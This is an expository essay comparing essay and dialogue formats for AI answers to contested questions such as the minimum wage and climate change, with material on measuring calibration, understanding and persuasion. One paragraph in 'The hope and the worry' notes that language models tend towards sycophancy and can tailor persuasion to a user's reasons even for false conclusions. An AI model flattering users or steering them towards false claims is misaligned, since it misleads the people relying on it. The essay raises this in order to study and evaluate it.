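# Dialogue and essay formats for AI answers to contested questions

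## The formats and the questions they are used on

People ask AI models contested questions, meaning questions that informed people disagree about, or that the public disagrees about although experts agree. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually replies with something like a short essay. It can also question the user, respond to the user's own reasons, or write an argument between several characters. The system's designer has to choose among these formats. Philosophers, teachers and journalists faced versions of this choice long before chatbots existed.

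### One question answered six ways

Take the question whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs.

For an essay, the model writes a few paragraphs in one voice. It might report that small minimum-wage increases seem to have eliminated few jobs, then discuss California's recent jump to $20 an hour for fast-food workers, which economists disagree about, and end with its own best guess. *Argument Collapse* (2026), which compares human and machine writing on public debates, collected essays like this from five LLMs by giving each only the debate question.

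In Socratic questioning, the questioner withholds their own answer and asks questions that help the other person state, test and revise theirs. The model asks what the user expects to happen at a burger restaurant when pay rises from $16 to $20, and what they base that on. Then it asks how someone who expected no job losses would reply, and whether the owner could cover the raise without cutting the payroll. These questions follow four stages: formulating a claim, evaluating the evidence, analysing counterarguments and exploring alternatives. *The Art of Socratic Inquiry* (2026), a paper on therapy conversations, takes these stages from earlier work with LLMs.

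The user can also go first. Suppose they write that firms buy less of anything that gets more expensive, including labour. The model replies only to that reason, answering that it holds where employers compete for workers, but that an employer with the power to set wages may have been underpaying, in which case a moderate minimum wage can raise pay without cutting staff. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), an entry in a competition for debating systems, prompts its model to challenge the user's claim with an evidence-based counter-argument, to help the user sharpen their own arguments. A model could also accept the user's reason and add to it.

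A scripted dialogue is a conversation between characters that the user reads or hears. For example, a café owner complains that four dollars an hour will mean losing a worker, and her sister, an economist, asks what would happen if she charged more for sandwiches. By the end, the owner has dropped one argument and kept another.

In a judged debate, one debater argues that a higher minimum wage costs jobs, another argues that it doesn't, and a judge, here the user, decides who is right. *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) gives a traditional running order for two LLMs: opening statements, several rounds of rebuttal, closing statements, and a verdict on the whole transcript. (The debaters there argued over how to classify a tweet, and a third model judged.)

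A panel has more speakers, such as an economist who finds job losses, an economist who finds none, a franchise owner and a cashier. Each gets a paragraph, and none has to win the argument. In *Argument Collapse*, for example, researchers produced such voices by giving a model a sketch of a real contributor's main argument, background and tone, and asking for an essay from that person's point of view.

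### Voices and speakers

The word "dialogue" covers five of these six formats, but it doesn't indicate how many voices the model writes or whether the user says anything.

| | The user only reads or judges | The user speaks |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes one voice | Essay | Socratic questioning; replying to the user's reasons |
| The model writes several voices | Scripted dialogue; judged debate; panel | A panel or debate that the user can question |

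The essay is the only monologue format in the table, a text in one voice that the user reads without replying. The others are dialogue formats because they have more than one voice, counting the user's. But Socratic questioning makes the user take part while the model keeps a single voice, whereas a script adds voices while the user still only reads. An experiment on one of these changes is weak evidence about the other. For example, a finding that tutoring helps students does little to show that a chatbot should write scripts about economics.

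Judged debate does not quite fit its cell, because the user gives a verdict at the end. Having to give one may make them read more carefully, but they contribute no argument.

The format depends on how many voices the user reads, not how many models run in the background. Suppose a company has two LLMs debate the minimum wage and a third pick the winner, then shows the user only the winning answer, written in paragraphs. The user is reading an essay, even if the debate improved it.

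Formats in the same cell also differ. The model withholds its own answer in Socratic questioning but gives it when replying to reasons. Characters in a script can concede or change their minds, whereas a debater argues its assigned side throughout.

### Three kinds of contested question

A good format for one contested question may be a bad one for another, because people contest questions for different reasons.

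Some questions are settled among experts but disputed in public. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, concluded in 2023 that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming". *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 1,068 American adults, in which 59 percent thought the warming was mostly human-caused and 27 percent thought it was mostly natural. A quarter believed that scientists disagree a lot about whether warming is happening. The paper cites reviews that put agreement among climate scientists on human-caused warming at 90 to 100 percent. So a model asked about the cause has to convey both the cause and the scientific agreement about it, and a format could convey the first while leaving the second unclear.

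Experts do disagree about how a minimum wage affects employment. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, notes in *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income* that many studies find little or no effect and many others find substantial job losses. Researchers also disagree about the effect of a single increase in California, which raised the minimum for workers at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour in April 2024. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in the revised version of *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, estimate that fast-food employment was about 3.5 percent lower after two years than it would otherwise have been. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California’s $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, used the same two government data sources and estimated an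 effect close to zero.

Dube states the result as an own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in employment for each one percent that the policy adds to wages. Dube's preferred comparison, which weights other places so that together they match California's earlier path, gives −0.04. Wages rose by about 7 percent, so this means roughly 0.3 percent fewer jobs. Across 32 versions of the analysis, the elasticity runs from −0.29 to +0.26, or very roughly from 2 percent fewer jobs to 2 percent more. The 3.5 percent loss lies outside that range. Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, used quite different data, including payroll records and phone-location counts of people entering restaurants, and also found no reduction in employment, as Fortune (2026) reported. The other side continued the dispute in October 2026 with *We Just Created More Than 1,000 Synthetic Controls* (Clemens,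 Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a further paper on the same law that takes up Dube's results.

Some answers to an open question can have more support than others, and people may not even be answering the same question. In 2021, the Kent Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked a panel of prominent economists whether a $15 federal minimum wage would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states. According to FEE, a free-market advocacy group, 45 percent agreed and 14 percent disagreed, so about four in ten did neither. The economists' comments are more informative than their votes. Hilary Hoynes of Berkeley would have disagreed if the statement had been about a substantial reduction. Abhijit Banerjee of MIT asked whether a doubling of wages with a one percent fall in employment would count as a yes or a no. A format that pushes people to pick a side on whether the minimum wage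 reduces employment leaves out Banerjee's question, which may be the one the user most needs to hear.

Other disputes would continue even if people agreed on the facts, because their values differ. CBO's *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023) estimates that a bill to raise the federal minimum wage to $17 would leave 0.7 million more people jobless and 0.4 million fewer in poverty. Someone can accept both estimates and still be unsure whether to support the bill.

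A dispute over California's minimum wage for fast-food workers comes close to a pure case. In *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026), on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok accepts estimates that the law eliminated about 18,000 jobs and raised restaurant prices by 3.3 to 3.6 percent. Tabarrok does not see a big win for workers, because poorer households spend more of their budgets on fast food. A reply in The Sling, *Was California's 2024 Minimum Wage Increase for Fast-Food Workers Bad Economic Policy?*, grants a job loss of 2.7 percent for the sake of argument and still calls the law a big win. At that rate, 973 of every 1,000 workers keep their jobs and gain $7,200 a year each. Together they could give $100,000 to each of the 27 others and still be $4.3 million ahead. On the higher prices customers pay, the reply argues that there is no objective way to weigh one group's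 gains against another's losses.

Whether to count the customers is a question of values, but the arithmetic is a matter of fact. The $7,200 figure is based on everyone's pay rising by the full four dollars, but Tabarrok's post puts the rise at roughly 8 percent relative to the rest of the country. Eight percent of $16 comes to about $2,300 over the same working year, or about $2.2 million for the 973. That is too little to cover the $100,000 payments, though it would cover payments of $36,000, a year's wages at the new rate. A model that treats the whole exchange as a clash of values and declines to take sides would leave the arithmetic unchecked.

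The U.S. Intellectual History Blog describes a related scheme by the philosopher Emily Robertson, written with schools in mind. Robertson distinguishes disagreements between experts and the public, disagreements only among experts, and maximal controversies, in which experts disagree and the public also has strong feelings and something at stake. The minimum wage seems to be a maximal controversy. Disputes over values should still have their own category, because even full agreement among economists would not end them.

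### Where the formats come from

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an enslaved boy how to double the area of a square, and after two wrong answers and many questions the boy finds the right one. The scene is the standard example of Socratic questioning, but it is also a scripted dialogue, whose reader doesn't have to answer the questions as the boy does. People have long confused Socratic questioning with scripted dialogue.

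In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, published in 1779, a young man named Pamphilus reports a conversation he heard among three older men. He opens with a letter about the dialogue form. He admits that dialogue loses order, brevity and precision, and that a writer who wants to avoid lecturing can easily end up with "Pedagogue and Pupil" instead. He recommends it for two sorts of subject. One is a point so obvious that it hardly admits of dispute, yet so important that it bears repeating, where lively characters make up for a stale topic. The other is a question so obscure that reason can't settle it, where "reasonable men may be allowed to differ". The minimum wage fits the second sort fairly well, but climate change doesn't quite fit the first, because Pamphilus assumes readers who already agree, and a quarter or more of the American public doesn't.

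Education researchers asked whether students learn more from a tutor who questions them than from one who explains, and later whether a computer program could do the tutor's job. A related debate is about how teachers should handle controversial topics. Michael Hand defended what he called the epistemic criterion in 2008 and answered its critics in *Revisited*. On this view, a teacher should stay neutral only where people can reasonably hold opposing views, and should otherwise teach the correct answer as correct. The criterion also matters when choosing a format for a chatbot's answers, because a debate or a panel looks neutral whatever the designer intended.

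Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, examined how four leading US newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002 and blamed the norm of balanced reporting for helping to pull public discussion away from the science. Maxwell Boykoff later gave the example of a 2009 CNN segment called "Climate Change Battle", in which the host introduced a founder of the Weather Channel as one of "two of the best experts on climate change" (University of Colorado, 2011). The blog Inkstain (2008) accepted that the coverage had a problem but objected that the 2004 paper confused the science of global warming with the question of what ought to be done about it. That objection is fair, and it also applies to chatbots. Many people who ask whether a minimum wage reduces employment want to know whether to vote for one, and the two questions may call for different formats.

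### The hope and the worry

The case for dialogue formats is that they reveal gaps in understanding that readers of an essay can miss. Someone can read three paragraphs on labour markets and agree with them without noticing that they couldn't explain why prices might rise instead of jobs disappearing. They are more likely to notice if they are asked to explain it. If that is right, people who take part in a dialogue should end up better calibrated, meaning their confidence more closely matches how often they are right, and better able to explain and apply the arguments than people who read an essay on the same question. The claim for scripts and debates has to be weaker, namely that readers notice their own bad reasons when they see someone else's fail.

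The objections differ between cells of the table. When the user speaks, the model learns which reasons the user finds persuasive and can tailor its argument to them, which works as well for a false conclusion as for a true one. The user may also express views that the model can agree with, and models tend towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of accuracy. A script that the user only reads carries neither risk in that form, but using several voices can create false balance, where two sides look equal although the evidence strongly favours one. A panel that takes questions could have all of these problems.

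All of this needs evidence. A user might feel they had learned a lot after a pleasant half hour of questions, yet do no better on a test than someone who spent five minutes reading a good essay.

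## Deciding what should improve and how to measure it

Suppose a designer gives one group of people an essay about the minimum wage and another group a Socratic conversation about it. Afterwards, the people who had the conversation might get more facts right (accuracy), be less sure of their wrong answers (calibration), explain the arguments better (understanding), or have moved closer to the other side (opinion change). A format can improve one of these outcomes while making another worse.

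### Four outcomes

Accuracy is the share of factual claims that someone judges correctly. A person who gets six claims in ten right and reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but not very accurate. Understanding includes being able to explain the arguments, apply them and restate them fairly. Opinion change is the difference between someone's opinion before and after the AI's answer.

A study that measures only accuracy can miss differences in calibration. In the experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that pictures of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with predictions from an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time, then took a test without it. One group saw the classifier's original, rather cautious probabilities, another saw more certain ones that matched its real accuracy, and a third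 saw only labels. All three groups became about three or four percentage points more accurate, but only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error fell from about 0.06 to 0.04, where zero is perfect.

Much of that gain seems to have come from people lowering their confidence on everything rather than from learning which cells were hard. A dialogue could have the same effect. Most people start out overconfident, so a debate that leaves everyone a bit less sure of everything could improve their calibration even if they learned nothing about the subject. On a settled question, this would do harm. Someone who was 95% sure that humans caused most of the recent warming, and is only 70% sure after an evenly matched debate, has become more moderate but moved further from the truth. The test therefore needs some claims that deserve high confidence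 and some that don't.

### Why opinion change is not improvement

Opinion change is easy to measure but hard to interpret. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 students argue either their own side or the opposite side of issues such as abortion law, in a live text debate or a written statement. The researchers coded movement towards the opposing side, or towards moderation, as positive, and called these changes "improvement".

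Their main aim was to reduce hostility between opponents, and it seems reasonable to count warmer feelings towards opponents as an improvement. But this coding also counts it as an improvement when a supporter or an opponent of a law moves towards the other side's position. They can't both be getting closer to the right answer unless it lies somewhere between them. Sometimes it does. For example, people who are certain about the employment effects of California's $20 minimum wage should probably be less certain, whichever side they are on. But the right answer about the cause of global warming doesn't lie between the two sides, and the central question about abortion has no established answer to score people against.

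Persuasion has the same problem, since it can serve a false claim as well as a true one. One check is to use the format to argue for a true claim with some people and a false claim with others. If both groups' opinions shift equally far toward the claim they heard, the format is only good at persuading. Opinion change shouldn't count as a success by itself, but it is still worth recording because a large shift on a question of values may mean the format is pushing people.

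### Scoring confidence

The usual score for confidence is the Brier score. Each person gives a probability that a claim is true, and the researcher subtracts it from the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), squares the difference, and averages over all the claims. Lower scores are better. The calculation is the same if people choose an answer and report their confidence in it, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

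Suppose someone is right on 6 of 10 claims and always reports 90% confidence. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, each right answer adds (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and each wrong answer adds (0 − 0.9)², or 0.81. The total is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30, an average of 0.33. With the same answers at 60% confidence, the total is 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40, an average of 0.24. Always reporting 50%, which expresses no knowledge either way, scores 0.25 however many answers are right, so it also beats always reporting 90% here.

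The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination (being more confident on the claims one gets right), and Murphy published a method for separating them in 1973. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) describes the score as an uncertainty term, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination. The uncertainty term is the score of someone who knows only the overall success rate. For 6 right out of 10, it is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24.

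| Confidence, with 6 of 10 right | Miscalibration penalty | Discrimination credit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every claim | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 50% on every claim | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 60% on every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 100% on two claims (both right), 50% on eight (four right) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The people in the last two rows are both perfectly calibrated, but only the one in the last row knows which answers to rely on. A format that teaches people something about the question should move them towards the last row, while one that only makes them more cautious will move them no further than the row above, so it is worth reporting the two parts separately as well as the total.

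The score also rewards honesty. Someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, and a worse score of 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90%. The honest report always has the best expected score, so researchers can pay people according to their Brier scores without encouraging them to misstate their confidence.

Published scores are easy to misread, though. *Calibration in Context* (2026) defines the Brier score as a sum over all possible answers, which doubles it for a true-or-false claim, so always saying 50% scores 0.50. Anyone comparing scores from different experiments, including those on AI debate, needs to check which version the researchers used. Scores from different sets of claims aren't comparable, because some sets are easier than others. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that a low score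 doesn't prove good calibration. Someone who gives ten claims 80% confidence each and gets them all right has an excellent score of 0.04 but is underconfident.

Ten claims per person is enough to compare large groups, since the averages will be fairly stable, but not to tell one user that they are overconfident. A well-calibrated person who is 90% confident in each of ten claims will still get seven or fewer right about one time in fourteen. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that estimating an individual's miscalibration often takes 100 or more answers, far more than most people would give a chatbot.

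### What can be scored when values are in dispute

A good conversation about a $17 federal minimum wage should leave people better at several things that can be scored, even though no score can show whether someone is right to support it.

The factual parts are the easiest. A researcher can ask whether the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to leave more or fewer people in poverty, and how confident the person is in their answer. This doesn't work for facts that experts dispute, because nobody can yet mark "California's $20 wage cost fast-food jobs" as true or false. The researcher can ask instead what each team of economists estimated, or ask for a forecast that time will settle, such as whether the state's official count of fast-food jobs will be higher next June than this June. (Forecasts make for a slow experiment, but no one can accuse the researcher of choosing the answers.)

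Researchers can also ask people to estimate what others think. In the University of Chicago's poll on a $15 federal minimum wage, 45 percent of the economists agreed that it would lower employment, so someone who guesses 80 percent is off by 35 points. If a format reduces the average error to 15 points, people have learned something from it about expert opinion, even if nobody has changed sides. The same method works for opponents' views, for example by asking what share of American adults think global warming is mostly natural. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* raises two problems with such questions. People sometimes give an extreme answer to show that they dislike the other side, and researchers tend to pick questions on which they expect big misperceptions. Paying for accurate answers should help with the first problem, and settling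 the list of questions before seeing any data helps a little with the second.

The most demanding test is whether opponents accept the user's restatement of their view. The economist Bryan Caplan named this the Ideological Turing Test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass as human. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, turned it into a scoring procedure. They recruited 600 people in Britain from both sides of debates over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, from 1 to 7, without knowing who had written them. Ten raters from each side rated each reason.

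Brand and colleagues used two pass marks. A reason passes the absolute mark if people who hold the view agree or strongly agree with it. It passes the relative mark if they agree with it at least as much as they do, on average, with reasons written by their own side. Only 32 percent of the reasons that vegans wrote on behalf of non-vegans passed the absolute mark, but 71 percent passed the relative one. The absolute mark makes vegans look bad at understanding other people because non-vegans were lukewarm even about each other's reasons, which they rated 4.49 on average, compared with 4.46 for the vegans' versions. The relative pass rates were about 65 percent for Brexit and 54 percent for vaccines.

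A designer who borrows this procedure should ask for first-person statements from the start and fail any that contain insults. The researchers instead put every reason into the first person and removed insults before the rating, so that raters couldn't guess who had written what. For example, a line about "one of those idiots" who expect to become magnetic became "I think I will become magnetic". But a test of whether someone can restate a view *fairly* should penalise insults.

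The test can also be too easy to be useful. Experimental History describes an experiment in which 902 Democrats and Republicans each wrote at least 100 words on why they belonged to a party, with half pretending to belong to the other one. Another 746 people tried to spot the fakes and did no better than chance. The writers fooled them without any training or conversation with a chatbot, so a format tested this way would have almost no room to show an improvement. The writers also couldn't judge their own performance, since their predictions of how many readers they would fool were unrelated to how many they did fool.

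Other versions are harder. Econlib quotes Clark McCauley's description of a 1972 study of students who supported the Vietnam War (hawks) or opposed it (doves). Hawks rejected more of the hawk statements written by doves than of those written by other hawks, and doves likewise rejected more of the dove statements written by hawks. A researcher could make the task harder for a chatbot's users by asking about one policy instead of a whole party, and by having the judges ask each writer a follow-up question. Someone who has memorised a slogan can write "small businesses can't absorb the cost", but may not know what to say when a judge asks why the businesses don't just raise prices.

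Passing as an opponent shows only one part of understanding. To test the other parts, the researcher can describe a case that none of the formats mentioned. For example, the only large hotel in a remote town might pay $15 an hour when the council sets a minimum wage of $17. The researcher can then ask participants what would happen to jobs if the hotel had to compete for workers, what would happen if it had been able to keep wages low because workers had nowhere else to go, and what evidence would help to tell which was the case. Nobody can answer these questions by remembering a number from an essay. Two people should mark the answers against a key written in advance, without knowing which format each participant used.

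### Why felt learning misleads

Users' own reports of whether they learned anything can be misleading, though they would be much easier to collect. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared the two in large introductory university physics courses. Students felt they had learned more from lectures but scored higher on tests after classes in which they took an active part (Harvard Gazette, 2019).

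People do not always underrate active learning, so researchers cannot correct for this by subtracting a consistent bias from felt learning. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, students felt that they had learned *more* in the active sessions. The paper suggests that medical students, who already have a degree, may be better at judging their own learning. Enjoyment is not a good substitute either, since *Opening up Minds with Argumentative Dialogues* (2023) reports no strong correlation between how people rated a dialogue and whether it made them more open-minded.

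Two experiments from 2026 tested this with chatbots. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues gave 43 people the same five arguments and five facts for recycling or for public transport. Fourteen read an essay, fourteen talked to a chatbot, and fifteen played a text adventure in which characters mentioned the facts. Software tracked which facts had come up so the chat and the game could cover all five. A day later, everyone took a multiple-choice quiz.

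| | Felt learning (out of 5) | Quiz after 24 hours (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 4.29 | 2.93 |
| Essay | 4.07 | 2.07 |
| Game | 3.30 | 2.60 |

People who played the game felt they had learned the least, but they scored higher on the quiz than the essay readers. Chatbot users felt they had learned the most and also scored highest. They averaged 0.86 more correct answers than the essay readers, which is quite a lot on a quiz where guessing among the four figures offered would get 1.25 right. But none of the differences in quiz scores was statistically significant, so even the order of the scores may be due to chance.

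There are other reasons not to read this as a win for dialogue. The chats lasted almost ten minutes on average and the games thirteen, whereas essay readers could leave after one or three minutes (the paper gives both figures). The chatbot users may simply have spent longer with the facts. The quiz tested only memory for figures, such as how many trees a ton of recycled paper saves, not understanding. All three formats also presented the case for only one side. After the chat, 79 percent of people considered the topic more important than before, compared with 29 percent after the essay. That is impressive persuasion, but it doesn't show whether they could have explained the opposing case.

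*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared four chatbots in a study of 85 people, mostly university students. One chatbot simply gave full answers. Another asked users to explain each answer back in their own words, a third offered counterarguments and likely misconceptions, and a fourth gave hints and held back the solution. Everyone used their chatbot to learn an academic concept and to solve a logic puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their own understanding and answered an open question, and a researcher graded their answers.

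On the concept, users of the plain chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5 but earned only 1.90 marks out of 3. On the puzzle, they earned 1.40 out of 4. One said that with the plain chatbot "you don't use that much brain cells". Those who had to explain the concept back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, and earned 2.36 out of 3, though the difference in marks was not statistically significant. On the puzzle, users who got hints did clearly better than plain chatbot users, by 1.14 standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how spread out people's scores are, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 SD small and 0.8 SD large.

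Eleftheriou and colleagues conclude that explaining back brought confidence closest to competence. That may be right, but they rated confidence out of 5 and marked the test out of 3, so their numbers can't show how overconfident anyone was. Asking people to predict their own mark would have been better. Questioning also wasn't the only difference between the groups. The plain chatbot gave long answers while the others kept to a paragraph or two, and only the others offered summaries and quizzes. Everyone took the test straight away. The result is decent evidence that hints beat a typical chatbot answer on a puzzle with a known solution, but it doesn't show that questioning beats a well-written essay on a contested question.

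### Comparing formats fairly

A fair comparison starts with the same content in both formats. If the essay gives one study and the dialogue gives three, the experiment partly tests how many studies to mention. The researcher can list the claims and arguments in advance, as Alavi and colleagues did, and check every conversation against the list. Conversations will sometimes include other material, which the researcher should also record.

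Equalizing time is harder. Making people spend ten minutes on a four-minute essay is unnatural, and cutting a conversation off after four minutes would ruin it. A better approach is to record the time and number of words for everyone, then compare the formats on total improvement when people use them as they like and on improvement per minute. A ten-minute chat might add one mark over a four-minute essay but still help less than reading the essay twice. A third group could read the essay twice to test this.

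The control should be the best essay the designer can produce for the same question. If the control group reads nothing, the comparison shows only that people learn from being told things. A long, disorganised answer from a default chatbot isn't a much better control.

Participants should be randomly assigned to a format. Gamba and colleagues randomly assigned people to their own side or the opposite one, but not to debating or writing. They ran all the debates first and the writing sessions later, shortly after the 2024 US presidential election. They checked that the two groups were similar, but any difference between debating and writing could still partly reflect the election.

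Their results show why people should be tested both immediately and later. Right after the session, people who had written in favour of the opposite side felt much warmer towards their opponents, but this had faded about two weeks later. The effect among those who had debated was smaller but lasted. If the experiment had ended that day, writing would have looked more effective. The delayed test should also take place without the AI, so that it measures what people have learned rather than what they can look up.

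A comparison of formats should include the people who quit. Alavi and colleagues paid participants $20, and only one failed to finish. Ordinary users can leave at any time, and a format that keeps asking them questions will probably lose more of them. In a hypothetical study, 400 people are assigned to an essay and 400 to a dialogue. The 380 who finish the essay average 60 percent on the test, and the 280 who finish the dialogue average 66 percent, a lead of six points. If those who left either format would have scored 45 percent, the averages for everyone assigned are about 59.3 and 59.7, a lead of less than half a point. The researcher should therefore send the test to everybody, including those who quit, and compare the groups as originally assigned. For people who don't answer, the researcher can report how the result changes under pessimistic guesses about their scores.

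### How many people it takes

Most of the experiments that a designer would like to rely on are too small. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if a difference of a given size is real. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference in SD, 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. To detect 0.2 SD takes about 390 people per group. To detect 0.5 SD takes about 64.

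A difference of 0.2 SD means that the average person in the better group would score higher than about 58 percent of the other group. Even a gain this small would be worth having for a chatbot that millions of people consult, and it is probably a more realistic hope for a ten-minute conversation than 0.8 SD.

Alavi and colleagues had 14 people in each of their essay and chatbot groups, so their experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 SD or more. If the SD of their quiz scores was around 1.3 questions (a guess), the chatbot's true lead would have had to be at least about 1.4 questions out of five. The lead they observed, 0.86 questions, would be about 0.66 SD, and reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 36 people per group. Their result therefore doesn't show that the formats are equally good, because it would occur fairly often whether the chatbot were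 much better or no better at all.

Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With 14 people per group, an observed difference has to be nearly 0.8 SD to be significant, so if the true effect is 0.2 SD, any significant result will exaggerate it about fourfold or more. Eleftheriou and colleagues had about 21 people per condition, so their estimate of 1.14 SD for hints is probably too high as well, though I would be surprised if the true effect were zero.

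If everyone takes a similar test beforehand, and scores on the two tests correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the first score cuts the number of people needed per group from about 390 to about 250. If a fifth of people never take the delayed test, however, a researcher who needs 390 results per group has to recruit about 490 people for each.

Comparing more formats also requires more participants. A study that splits 400 people between one essay and one dialogue can detect a difference as small as about 0.28 SD. If it splits them among an essay and three kinds of dialogue, the smallest difference it can detect between any two formats rises to about 0.4 SD. Two dialogue formats probably differ less from each other than either does from an essay, and detecting a gap of 0.1 SD between them would take nearly 1,600 people in each group.

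## Writing the essay that a dialogue has to beat

The strong essay that a fair comparison needs can take several forms, which differ mainly in how they treat opposing arguments.

### Four designs

| Design | On the minimum wage |
|---|---|
| One-sided | "California's $20 fast-food wage cost few jobs, if any. Dube estimates a loss of about 0.3 percent." |
| Two-sided, no rebuttal | The same, plus: "Another team of economists estimates a loss of about 3.5 percent." |
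| Two-sided, with rebuttal | The same again, plus: "But Dube analysed the same government data in 32 ways, and the largest loss was roughly 2 percent." |
| Refutation text | "You may have heard that economists agree that minimum wages cost a lot of jobs. That is wrong. Many studies find substantial losses, but many others find little or no effect." |

The first three argue for the same conclusion. A refutation text starts from a mistaken belief the reader may hold, says it is wrong, and gives the correct account. The correction has to rest on an established fact, so the example corrects a mistake about what economists think, not about how many jobs California lost.

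### Mentioning the other side and answering it

Psychologists have compared one-sided and two-sided messages since the 1940s. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis pooled many of the results, and *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives its main figures. In 42 experiments, messages that refuted opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages, by a correlation of 0.08 (about 0.16 SD). In 65 experiments, messages that only mentioned opposing arguments were less persuasive than one-sided messages, by a correlation of 0.05 (about 0.1 SD). Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis had found the same pattern.

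Both effects are small, and a writer can't count on either. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled all 107 experiments, with 20,111 people, and got an average correlation of −0.002, roughly what one would expect if the two effects cancel out. Their prediction interval, the range in which the results of 95 percent of similar future experiments should fall, ran from −0.28 to 0.27, or nearly 0.6 standard deviations in either direction. Pooling the two kinds of message explains only a little of that spread.

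Giving more evidence was a safer choice, with an average advantage of about 0.46 SD across 31 experiments and a prediction interval entirely above zero. Among the 30 choices that O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed, only a sales technique that works by briefly confusing people was as dependable.

These experiments measured whether a message moved people's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour in the direction its writer wanted, often on subjects like condoms or dental care. They can't show that a rebuttal improves understanding, but they suggest that a writer loses little by presenting opposing arguments and answering them.

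Leaving those arguments unanswered is riskier on a settled question. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) reports three experiments with 1,124 people who believed in homeopathy. Participants read about a few studies that favoured homeopathy and about the scientific consensus that it works no better than a placebo. In the third experiment, one group read only about the consensus. That group gave up its belief most often, and three of the four groups that read about both did so significantly less often. The fourth group read about the favourable studies first and rated how trustworthy the research was before learning of the consensus, which may have made it awkward to dismiss the research afterwards.

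None of the versions directly explained why the favourable studies were misleading. It might have helped to add a sentence saying that a few positive results will turn up by chance when researchers run many trials, but the experiment didn't test that.

On an open question, a writer who always adds a rebuttal may invent one. If the opposing argument has no good answer, the writer should say so and express less confidence in the essay's conclusion.

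### Correcting a mistake directly

The evidence for refutation texts is stronger, and the outcomes measured are closer to what a designer wants. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, pooled 76 studies, with 10,265 people in total, that compared a refutation text with an ordinary text on the same content. Readers of the refutation texts did 0.37 SD better on measures of accurate beliefs, so the average one scored higher than about 64 percent of those who read the ordinary texts. They also held inaccurate beliefs less strongly, by 0.38 SD. Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, found a similar advantage of 0.41 SD across 44 comparisons.

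The leading explanation is that the reader has the mistake and the correction in mind at the same time, and so notices that they conflict. This might also help readers judge how well they understand. In an experiment on statistics, students with more misconceptions were more overconfident about their comprehension after reading a standard text, but not after reading a refutation text.

Some researchers had worried that repeating a mistake would make people believe it more, but Danielson and colleagues found no sign that this was a widespread problem. The advantage was about as large on controversial topics, such as climate change and vaccination, as on others. It also held when the ordinary text presented both sides without refuting either, as a cautious chatbot might do by default.

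The average effect on attitudes was small (0.08 SD) and not statistically significant, although only seven studies measured it. If this holds up, it would be a good result for chatbots, because they could correct a user's mistake about the minimum wage without pushing the user towards supporting or opposing it.

Some refutation texts will probably still do worse than ordinary ones, since the prediction interval for the effect on accurate beliefs ran from −0.53 to 1.26 SD. Danielson and colleagues tested 26 features of the texts, readers and studies, and none explained why the effects varied.

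### How much dialogue fits in an essay

An essay can include an objection and an answer to it, which is already a small dialogue. For example, the objection might be that a restaurant owner couldn't pay $20 an hour without laying someone off, and the answer might be that owners also raised their prices. A reader who had the same objection gets an answer without typing anything.

An essay writer can't find out what each reader believes, so the writer has to guess. Suppose 40 percent of sceptical readers are thinking about layoffs, 25 percent about automation, and the rest about one of a dozen other things. Answering the objections about layoffs and automation covers 65 percent of these readers, and each further answer makes the essay longer for everybody.

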